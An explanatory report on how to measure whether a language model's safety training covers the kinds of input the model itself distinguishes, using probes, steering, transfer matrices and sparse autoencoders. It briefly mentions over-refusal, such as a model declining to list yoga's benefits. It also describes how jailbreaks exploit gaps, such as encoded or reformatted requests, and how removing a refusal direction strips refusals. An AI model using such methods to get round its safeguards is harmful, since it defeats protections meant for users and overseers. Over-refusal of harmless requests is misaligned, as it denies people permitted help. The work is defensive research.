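# Mapping safety training coverage onto the domains a language model itself distinguishes

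## Safety training and the categories used to plan it

Safety training teaches a language model that can already produce text to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers plan it with lists of harm topics, languages, and sometimes request formats. They collect training examples for each entry and later test the finished model entry by entry. Such a list is a human taxonomy that records how people sort requests, and the model may sort them differently. The model may not distinguish between two harms that are listed separately, and it may handle requests under a single entry quite differently depending on their wording. Training that covers every entry can therefore miss a whole group of inputs. Mapping safety coverage means finding the groups that the model itself distinguishes, called its model domains, and checking how many of them the training reaches.

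### Two stages of very unequal size

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) uses the usual name for this, self-supervised training. The data can be very broad because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text in many languages, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video.

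Post-training follows, usually in steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training uses a better and a worse answer to the same request, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Safety examples are a minority of this material.

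Developers rarely publish how much of their training data is devoted to safety. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its open model family, Olmo 3, so the share can be calculated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The supervised stage for its reasoning version used 2,253,916 prompts, of which 86,224, or 3.8%, came from three safety collections. For the preference stage of a sibling version, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 26,706 safety pairs, roughly a tenth of the total. Those pairs contain about 28 million tokens, counting the prompt and both answers, or about one for every 200,000 in pretraining. The safety prompts are also short, averaging 54 tokens, or a couple of sentences, compared with 774 for prompts in the same dataset's long-context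 portion.

### Lists of harms

Developers use taxonomies to decide what counts as a safe answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) assume that every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and that each category has a written specification of what the model may say. In the supervised stage, they show a reasoning model the prompt and the specification and record its reasoning and answer. They then train a new model to produce that reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. In reinforcement learning, they score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A fully helpful answer that plainly breaks the policy earns 1 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal that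 offers a useful, safe alternative might earn 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The method replaced an older one that taught the model only to comply fully or refuse outright. It still depends on the categories, because *s* is graded against the specification for the prompt's category.

CatQA is a typical taxonomy, and researchers use it often. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) introduced it as a test set based on the uses prohibited by OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's Llama 2 policy. It has 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions, for a total of 550 questions.

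| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | Theft and robbery; cybercrime; drugs; trafficking in people; weapons |
| Child abuse | Neglect; physical abuse; psychological abuse; sexual exploitation; predators online |
| Hate, harassment and violence | Cyberbullying; extremism and terrorism; racial hatred; intolerance of religions; violence based on gender |
| Malware | Ransomware; adware; spyware; trojans; malicious programs in general |
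| Physical harm | Making weapons; assault; self-harm; handling dangerous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | Job scams; investment scams; financial fraud; manipulating markets; stealing intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | Phishing; scams; stolen identities; counterfeits; misleading advertising |
| Adult content | Erotic writing; pornography; nude images; sexual dialogue; adult humor |
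| Political campaigning | Lobbying; activism; election ads; partisan commentary; false political information |
| Privacy violation | Surveillance; location tracking; doxxing; stolen data; making deepfakes |
| Tailored financial advice | Tax planning; managing debt; retirement planning; investing in property; personal investments |

These categories reflect the concerns of the policy writers who drew them up. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm, and scams under both economic harm and fraud. Retirement planning is listed at the same level as malware, presumably because a company may not want its model giving personal financial advice. Every item is a short question, written in English and later translated into Chinese and Vietnamese, so the list has categories for topics but not for the form a request takes.

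Other teams use different categories. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) found no standard way to categorize safety issues and chose six broad types of harm for *SG-Bench*. The industry consortium MLCommons has since published a list of 12 hazards, AILuminate, as a public reference. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) starts from those 12 but uses seven, partly because some hazards, including weapons, have too little public training data to support a category. In *STAR-1* (2025), a model sorts harmful instructions into eight categories and labels the rest "Other", which the training set excludes. Much of the "Other" group is harmless, but some of it is requests on which people disagree.

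The category lists are arbitrary but still useful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) labels its training and test prompts with 11 policy-based categories. After standard preference training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% in the other categories. The harmful response rate was 32.6% for economic harm, which made up 3.4% of the training data, and 8.3% for physical harm, which made up 12.2%. Some topics may be harder than others, so the comparison does not prove that having little training data caused the failures, but categories with little data are a sensible place to look for failures first.

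Lists also help developers locate a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), 94.67% of responses were harmless, nearly two percentage points fewer than for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from illegal substances. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service, 99.53% of responses were harmless.

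A category that appears fully covered can still have gaps, though. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports an audit of 20 datasets, one language at a time. The audit found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili, even though the datasets are advertised as broadly multilingual. Closer auditing can find such gaps because the missing languages and topics are already among the categories someone uses.

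### Mismatched generalization

Some gaps in safety training don't appear in any of the categories used to plan it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why models with extensive safety training still answered harmful requests when users presented them in unusual ways.

Safety training can fail because of competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts put these aims in conflict. The model may then comply with a harmful request even if the safety data covers the topic. Generalization is mismatched because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities on inputs where it was never trained to refuse. The clearest case was encoded text. GPT-4 had apparently learned a common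 encoding scheme during pretraining, and it answered harmful requests in that encoding that it refused in plain English.

Adding examples from the missing region may fix a mismatch, but a conflict between objectives can persist even when the data is complete. Wei and colleagues also doubted that larger models would solve either problem, since scale adds new abilities that safety training may fail to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

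Their 2023 experiments are now dated. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts they evaluated, including all 32 adapted from the developers' own testing. Defenses have changed a good deal since. In September 2026 OpenAI described trained refusals as one layer among several, alongside separate classifiers and offline detection. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to get around safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2023 diagnosis was also partly inference, because the team could not inspect the training data of these commercial models and wrote only that encoded requests were "likely" missing from it.

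Peláez-González and colleagues later redrew the idea as a picture of overlapping regions. The largest region holds everything in pretraining. It contains a helpful region and a harmful region, made up of the responses in the preference data. Competing objectives belong to the overlap of those two, and mismatched generalization belongs to the part of pretraining outside both. Their picture adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of the harmful region where examples exist but are too sparse for the model to refuse reliably. This is useful because it makes coverage a matter of degree. However, the regions are conceptual and based on the contents of the datasets, and nobody has measured whether a given model divides its inputs along the same borders.

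The kinds of input that safety training covers are probably not the same as the kinds in its dataset. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, observes that fine-tuning happens mostly in English but tends to generalize to many other languages, so a model can handle inputs safely even when the safety data has none like them. It also warns that this generalization can fail "in unpredictable ways", for instance in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. It cites a study of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, in which including a few examples of a new kind of input did not predict good performance on that kind. The survey adds that safety fine-tuning can only mitigate undesirable capabilities that developers know about.

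Format can matter as much as language. Mou and colleagues gave 13 models 1,442 harmful requests directly, and the models did very well. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers turned the same content into multiple-choice questions or asked the models to judge whether an answer was safe. No breakdown by topic would reveal this drop, though it overstates the danger because picking the wrong option is a milder failure than writing harmful instructions.

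### Hidden states, directions and probes

Researchers can look for how a model itself groups inputs by examining its internal computation. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token. Researchers can treat this list, called a hidden state or activation, as a point in space. Inputs that the model processes similarly tend to have points near each other.

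Suppose a model's hidden state were a list of only two numbers. Harmful questions in English have states near (2, 7), and harmless questions on the same topics have states near (2, 1). The harmfulness direction is the shift from the harmless group to the harmful one, (0, 6), which changes only the second number. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to find out what information they contain. Here, a probe could use the rule "harmful if the second number is above 4". Now suppose requests in some other form have states near (8, 3) if they are harmful and (8, 1) if they are harmless. The first number distinguishes these requests from the English questions. The second number still rises with harm, but only by 2, so the rule classifies all of them as harmless.

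Pushing a hidden state along the refusal direction raises or lowers the chance that the model refuses. This direction can differ from the harmfulness direction, since a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Similarly, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

The choice of comparison text matters a lot. *SafeSteer* (2025) pairs harmful questions from three CatQA categories with harmless ones on the same topics. If the harmless text were unrelated, the difference between the groups would partly reflect subject matter. AI developers already use such tools outside research. OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic lists real-time probes among its production safeguards. Something like the invented second group also appears in real models. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource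 Languages* (2026) finds that prompts within one low-resource language are close to each other but only weakly connected to the English safety geometry.

### A full list and a missing group

Safety training can leave gaps even when its list of topics is complete. Suppose a developer takes a list of 11 topics, writes 200 training questions for each, and keeps another 50 per topic for testing. The trained model answers 11 of the 550 test questions and refuses the rest, so its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers, is 2% overall and at most 4% on any topic. But some customers reach the model through office software that turns every request into a form with fields. Whatever the topic, the model's hidden states for forms are far from those for questions, and its compliance rate on harmful forms is 40%. If forms make up a tenth of harmful requests, the true overall rate is 0.9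 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, almost three times the measured rate.

Doubling the number of questions in every topic would probably do little for the forms. A few hundred forms on two or three topics might be enough if refusing forms on one topic carries over to forms on others, but the list doesn't show whether it does. Planning from the list can also waste effort. If the model treats phishing and scams as one thing, separate quotas for them add very little.

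A mapping exercise therefore needs roughly these steps:

1. Collect inputs that vary in topic, language and format independently, and match each harmful request with a harmless one that resembles it in everything else.
2. Record the hidden states and look for groups without using the human labels.
3. Test whether the groups matter to behavior. Intervene on the hidden states, or train refusal on one group and measure the change in another, an effect known as transfer.
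4. Lay the existing safety data over the map and estimate coverage: how much of the input space, weighted by use or risk, lies close enough to that data for refusal to carry over.
5. Predict from the map where the model will fail, and check the predictions on fresh requests against those from a plain topic list.
6. Add training data for the gaps, then measure compliance with harmful requests and also refusals of harmless ones.
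7. Redraw the map, since training shifts the hidden states, and add out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the data that safety training covered.

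## Building a map of the domains a model distinguishes

Mapping a model's domains requires a test for whether two groups of inputs belong to the same domain. There are three reasonable tests, ranging from one that takes minutes to one that can take hundreds of training runs, and their results sometimes differ.

### Three working definitions

A domain can be a cluster, meaning a set of inputs whose hidden states lie close to each other and far from the rest. To test for clusters, researchers run each prompt through the model once, group the hidden states, and check that the same groups appear with new prompts. This test doesn't measure refusal, so a model could keep French and German far apart in its hidden states and still refuse equally well in both.

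A domain can also be a set of inputs whose refusals respond to the same internal direction. To test this, researchers compute a direction from one group of prompts, add it to the hidden states while the model processes a second group, and count how many more of those prompts the model refuses. If refusals increase about as much as they do with a direction computed from the second group itself, the two groups share a domain. The test requires the model to generate answers but doesn't require training it.

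Finally, a domain can be a set of inputs where safety training on some carries over to the others. To test this, researchers train the model to refuse harmful prompts in one group, then measure how often it complies with those in a group left out of training.

Transfer is the closest measure of what developers want to know, which is how adding data in one domain will affect others. Clusters and directions only help them guess. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) includes a case where a guess based on directions could easily have been wrong. It used the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers on cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity for preference training and for steering, which adds the average difference between safe and unsafe answers to the hidden states. The models were then tested on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak. Before either intervention, Meta's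 Llama-3.1-8B complied with 61.2% of the cybercrime requests. Preference training on physical harm cut that to 24.9%, while steering with the physical-harm direction only cut it to 56.7%. Steering was weak on this model even with cybercrime's own direction, which left compliance at 58.2%, so the small effect of the physical-harm direction is little evidence that the two topics are unrelated.

The transfer test requires a training run for every group. A plan with 11 topics, 7 languages and 4 forms has 308 groups, and training on each one three times, to average out chance, takes 924 runs. It makes sense to use clusters and directions to pick a few candidate groups, and to run the test only where the result would change the data plan. Transfer also depends on the training method, the amount of data and the starting model, not only on the inputs, and it can be stronger from one group to another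 than the reverse.

### Prompts that vary one thing at a time

Most safety datasets are poorly suited to mapping because their topics, languages and formats are correlated. If nearly all the Swahili prompts are about fraud, a cluster of them could reflect the language or the topic. Writing the same number of prompts for every combination of these features avoids the problem. For example, four topics, three languages, three formats (say a question, a form with fields, and a piece of code to complete) and two settings (an ordinary chat and an assistant inside office software) make 72 combinations. With 50 harmful prompts in each and a harmless version of every one, the set has 7,200 prompts.

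Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote 100 pairs of harmful prompts and harmless counterparts for each CatQA category, 20 per subcategory, matched in topic and sentence form. For example, they paired a question about claiming a tax refund with a stolen identity with one about filing one's own refund correctly. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This filter gives a clean harmfulness direction, but a coverage map also needs the harmful prompts that the model answers, because those are the failures it should help to explain. A mapper should therefore set them aside when computing directions and put them back afterward.

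### Layer and token position

The map depends on which layer and which token the mapper takes the hidden states from.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, measured how much a harm direction changes from layer to layer. They ran social media posts through four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, they computed the direction from ordinary posts to posts about self-harm. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. Average similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between neighboring layers, but 0.14 to 0.38 between the first third of the network and the last third. A direction from an early layer is therefore of little use in a late one, and comparing two groups' directions makes sense only within the same layer.

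In their results, the best layer depends on the measure. Probes were most accurate in the last layer or the one before it. But in the 28-layer Llama 3.2-3B, on one of the two datasets, the gap between the groups' averages relative to the spread within each group was largest at layer 14. Google's Gemma-3-4B had some of the most accurate probes but the smallest gap, which suggests that its self-harm signal is spread across many directions. The posts are statements by people, though, not requests to a model. In one dataset, the comparison posts also had no sensitive content of any kind, so the directions probably capture, in part, sensitive subject matter in general.

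The harm signal can also emerge at different layers for different kinds of prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the signal through every layer and found that it emerged around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. A map drawn at layer 10 might show the jailbreaks as harmful and miss the stereotypes. They also built a harm detector from these signals and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector scored 80.4 using only the early third of the layers, 84.9 using the late third and 86.3 using all of them. Random directions scored 77.2, so the early layers improved on that baseline by about 3 points and the late layers by nearly 8.

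The choice of token matters about as much. The same detector scored 86.3 with the last token's state, 84.1 with the average over all tokens and 80.6 with the first token. The last token does well because the model computes its state from everything before it. Park and colleagues used the last token of the user's own text, leaving out the fixed markers that chat software adds afterward. Using the last token is risky for a map that includes different forms, because a question ends in a question mark and a form may end in a bracket, so the two could separate just because of their final characters. Repeating the map with averaged states is an easy way to check.

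Someone building the map can save states from four or five depths in a single pass and draw the map at each depth. Groups that appear at only one depth are somewhat suspect.

### Directions, cosine similarity and silhouette

The simplest way to find a group's harmfulness direction is to subtract one average from another, which gives the difference in means:

*v* = (average state of the harmful prompts) − (average state of their harmless twins)

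When the twins are well matched, topic and language mostly cancel out. The formula ignores how widely the prompts scatter around their averages. Mohammad and Bayazıt tried a method that accounts for this scatter, but on Llama it raised F1 only from 85.8 to 86.3. More seriously, the formula can't show what the model uses the direction for. If the model refused every harmful prompt in the set and answered every twin, the subtraction captures harmfulness and refusal together. Only an intervention can then show whether the direction affects refusals.

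Cosine similarity compares the directions of two groups:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 can mean real overlap. But hidden states aren't spread evenly in all directions, so mappers should find the chance level by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels and recomputing the cosine.

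A high cosine doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will carry over. In the earlier two-number example, the harmfulness directions (0, 6) and (0, 2) have a cosine of 1, yet the probe failed on the second group. Cosine doesn't depend on the directions' lengths or the groups' positions.

A cosine of zero doesn't prove independence either, because later layers can evidently turn one direction into another. Park and colleagues removed the part of each category's direction that it shared with a general harm direction, so the remainder had a cosine of zero with general harm at that layer. When they added the remainder to the model's states on harmless prompts at one layer, the states in later layers usually moved toward general harm, and they moved further than when the researchers added random directions that also had a cosine of zero.

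To find clusters, many researchers use k-means. They choose a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centers among the states, assigns each state to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. The silhouette score then measures how well the clusters separate. For each prompt,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and *b* is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, *s* is 6/8 = 0.75. A score near 1 means the prompt is well inside its cluster, and a negative score means it's closer to another one. The average over all prompts is useful for comparing two ways of grouping the same states. It rewards whichever difference takes up the most room in the hidden states, whether or not that difference has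 anything to do with refusal.

### Filling a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each group used in training and a column for each group used in testing. To fill a row, researchers train a fresh copy of the starting model to refuse one group's harmful prompts and answer their harmless twins, then test it on held-out prompts from every group. Every row should use the same number of examples and several random seeds.

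Guan and colleagues measured a matrix of this kind. These are the compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three seeds, with the jailbreak included in every test request:

| Preference training on | Cybercrime requests | Physical-harm requests | Toxicity requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Cybercrime (787 pairs) | 42.3% | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Physical harm (1,500 pairs) | 24.9% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
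| Toxicity (1,500 pairs) | 35.8% | 16.0% | 3.1% |

Raw rates are hard to compare because the columns start at different levels. A ratio helps:

transfer from A to B = (drop on B after training on A) / (drop on B after training on B)

From toxicity to physical harm, the ratio is (40.0 − 16.0) / (40.0 − 15.6) = 0.98, so toxicity data worked almost as well on physical harm as physical-harm data did. From physical harm to cybercrime, the ratio is 36.3 / 18.9 = 1.9, so physical-harm data worked nearly twice as well on cybercrime as cybercrime data did.

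That odd result probably comes from the experiment's design. The cybercrime row had about half as many training pairs, and those pairs had to involve both cybercrime and privacy violations, while the test requests came from a different benchmark's category for computer intrusion. With only 67 to 75 test requests per topic, a single request also shifts a rate by more than a percentage point in any one run. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the ratio is meaningless because training on cybercrime didn't reduce cybercrime compliance, which was 37.3% before and 38.3% after.

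The matrix also needs a column for the harmless twins, because a model that refuses more of everything will seem to show excellent transfer. In a separate experiment with more training pairs, preference training raised the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused from 47.6% to 69.2%. A drop in compliance should count as transfer only if the model still answers the harmless twins as it did before.

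Fitting a probe takes little compute, so probes can help decide which training runs to do. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fits a probe on seven of the eight categories in XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe lookalikes, and tests it on the eighth. A category on which this probe does badly is a good candidate for its own training run. This comparison requires prompts that are hard to classify. On BeaverTails, where harmful and harmless prompts are less closely matched, the probes separated them almost perfectly, which left little difference between categories to find. A good probe score on a category also doesn't prove that refusals trained on other categories will carry over to it.

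### When clusters and transfer disagree

Suppose a developer has prompts about fraud and weapons in English and Swahili, and the model's hidden states have three numbers:

| Group | Harmful prompts | Harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| English fraud | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| English weapons | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Swahili fraud | (10, 4, 0) | (10, 1, 0) |
| Swahili weapons | (10, 0, 4) | (10, 0, 1) |

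The first number depends on language. The second rises with harm in fraud prompts, and the third rises with harm in weapons prompts.

With one harmful prompt from each group, the English fraud prompt is 5.7 away from English weapons, 10 from Swahili fraud and 11.5 from Swahili weapons. If the developer groups the prompts by language, *a* is 5.7, *b* is the average of 10 and 11.5, and the silhouette is 0.47. Grouping them by topic gives −0.14. The other three prompts have the same scores, so the prompts clearly cluster by language rather than topic.

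The harmfulness directions tell a different story. For fraud, the direction is (0, 3, 0) in both languages, a cosine of 1. For weapons it is (0, 0, 3), which has a cosine of 0 with fraud. The developer then trains on each group in turn, starting from a compliance rate of 60% everywhere, and gets this transfer matrix:

| Trained on | English fraud | English weapons | Swahili fraud | Swahili weapons |
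|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fraud | 5% | 50% | 12% | 54% |
| English weapons | 49% | 6% | 53% | 14% |
| Swahili fraud | 10% | 52% | 6% | 51% |
| Swahili weapons | 52% | 11% | 50% | 7% |

Refusal carries over between languages but hardly at all between topics. Suppose a developer can train on only two groups, and each kind of request ends up at the lower of the two resulting rates. A developer who relies on the clusters will pick one group from each language, perhaps fraud in both. The rates will then be 5% and 6% for fraud but 50% and 51% for weapons, an average of 28%. A developer who relies on the transfer matrix will train on fraud and weapons in English, and the average will be about 9%.

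A trainer should therefore divide the data by transfer grouping. The language clusters are still a useful reminder to test in Swahili, where compliance remains at 12% to 14%. A small amount of Swahili data might close that gap. Another model, or a language with less training text, could produce the opposite matrix, in which case the trainer should divide the data by language.

### Other choices that change the map

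The number of clusters affects which domains appear on the map. In the example, k-means with two clusters splits the data by language, and with four it finds every combination of language and topic. No number of clusters gives a split by topic alone. Starting with too many clusters and merging pairs that show high transfer in both directions is safer, because a cluster that is too broad can hide a gap in coverage.

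Projecting the states can have an even larger effect. If the developer keeps only their components along the two harmfulness directions, the language number disappears. The silhouette for grouping by topic rises to 1, and the one for grouping by language falls to −0.5, which agrees with the transfer matrix. Projected states are therefore better for predicting transfer. But the projection keeps only the kinds of harm the developer already knew about. If the model represents harm in an unfamiliar format along a different direction, the projection removes it, and those prompts look harmless. Raw states are better for noticing such a format.

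The map also depends on which version of the model is used. Mapping a base model, which has had only pretraining, shows which distinctions existed before refusal training. That helps in planning safety training from scratch, but a base model seldom refuses consistently, so the direction test hardly works on it. A developer adding data to a safety-trained model needs to map that model instead, to see how far its current refusals extend. The harm-direction studies described above all used instruction-tuned models, so they can't show how much of the structure existed before that tuning.

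Fine-tuning a model can make even a good map of it out of date. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their preference-trained models on ordinary, harmless instructions, average compliance under one type of jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. A developer who fine-tunes a model after mapping it needs to rerun at least the behavioral tests.

### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering puts each prompt in a single group, but a Swahili request about fraud has something in common with other Swahili prompts and with other fraud. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can record both. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned directions, called features. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a basic version:

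*z* = ReLU(*xW*), *x̂* = *zW*ᵀ

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

Here *x* is the hidden state and *W* holds one direction for each feature. *z* lists how active each feature is, with ReLU replacing negative numbers with zero, and *x̂* is the state rebuilt from those features. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalizes activity, which keeps most features at zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. An SAE for a model with 2,304 numbers in each hidden state might have 73,728 features.

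An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the text that activates it most. Li and colleagues found one feature for questions about robbery and burglary, another for cheating in exams, and another for the word "According".

To measure coverage with these features, they first collect a broad reference set for a task and list the relevant features it activates. Feature activation coverage is the share of those features that a training set also activates. If harmful requests in the reference set activate 200 relevant features and the safety data activates 150 of them, coverage is 0.75, and the other 50 features are gaps to fill. In tests on detecting toxic requests, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained models' performance, while measures based on wording or general text similarity correlated only weakly with it. This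 is encouraging, but detecting toxic requests is a different task from refusing them. The measure can also overstate coverage, since one example is enough to count a feature as covered.

One of their results seems to count against the idea that every model needs its own map. When they chose training data for Qwen2-7B, features from a Llama model worked better than Qwen's own by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points. The two models may share many distinctions, or the Llama SAE may have been better.

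Choosing which features are relevant can reintroduce the human taxonomy. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge which features related to toxicity, and it rejected "According" as a mere text pattern. *SAFER* (2025), a study of a reward model, selects the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the top score. This is sensible for ordinary harm topics, but a feature for "text laid out as form fields" would also look like a mere text pattern, and forms were where refusal failed in the earlier example. Anyone looking for gaps in how safety training covers different formats should keep such features and test whether compliance changes with them.

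In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) score a model on each feature without choosing categories first. They average the model's results over all test items, weighted by how strongly each item activates the feature. The same calculation works for compliance. If two harmful prompts activate a form-field feature with strengths 3 and 1, and the model complies only with the first, compliance for that feature is 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. Across ten benchmarks, they found 314 features, about 1% of the total, that the test items practically never activated, including features for an assistant explaining its limitations.

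Features for politely declining inappropriate requests were among the lowest-scoring. These scores may mostly reflect unnecessary refusals rather than a safety gap, because the ten benchmarks covered facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias, where declining to answer usually loses points. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a feature can score badly just because it appears in hard questions. They also found that SAEs from two different models matched on broad themes, but not feature by feature.

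The biggest doubt is whether SAEs find the model's real distinctions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial states from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, which would normally pass as a good result, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. On standard tests with real models, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability.

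This pattern is troubling for safety coverage because the inputs that training misses are often rare. More data may help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that standard performance scores level off with little data, while getting the same features from separate training runs takes much more. The choice of data also matters. Researchers trained the SAEs in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) on about 206,000 states per model, all from safe text. That suits their aim of flagging anything unusual, but an SAE that has never processed harmful requests may have no features that distinguish between kinds of harmful request. Mappers can check for missing features with the prompt grid. If no feature responds to a rare combination they know is there, such as Swahili forms, the SAE is probably missing others that nobody thought to include.

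## Testing whether harm topics are separate domains

Safety lists are mostly lists of topics, so the first thing to test is whether a model treats topics such as fraud, weapons and hate as separate domains. Models represent harm partly separately by topic, but the step from representing harm to refusing seems to be largely shared. These findings don't settle how to divide up training data, because that would take experiments that train refusal on some topics and test it on others, and few exist.

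### Evidence for one shared mechanism

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean hidden states for 128 harmful instructions from four datasets and for 128 harmless ones, at many layers and token positions. They kept the single direction that affected refusal most while changing little else. Removing it from the hidden states sharply reduced refusals of 100 other harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

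These results are hard to explain if each topic has its own mechanism. Suppose 11 topics had 11 refusal directions of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Their average would point only slightly toward each one, so removing that average direction would leave 10/11 of every topic's refusal signal in place, and most refusals should have survived.

Refusals unrelated to harm share part of their direction with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each set has one prompt that the model should refuse because it can't have the information needed to answer (such as a question about a fictional person), one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity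 of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. A probe fitted to safety refusals also classified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe fitted to knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The two kinds differed mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first decides to refuse and only then determines the reason.

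Arditi and colleagues tested only models that answer immediately, and refusal may be less simple in reasoning models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, disrupts simple steering of refusal in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

Finding one effective direction doesn't show that it's the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals of harmless requests and removing it prevented refusals of harmful ones, with little change to other answers. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

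*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* ≥ 0

where the *b*s are directions at right angles to each other. Any direction in the cone affects refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, so Wollschläger and colleagues also applied a stricter test. Two directions count as independent only if removing one doesn't change how closely the hidden states align with the other at any layer. Several directions passed, although each new one tended to affect refusal less than those before it. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

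This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but not for one mechanism per topic. Every direction was optimized on the same mixed prompts with the same target answers, so nothing tied one direction to fraud and another to weapons.

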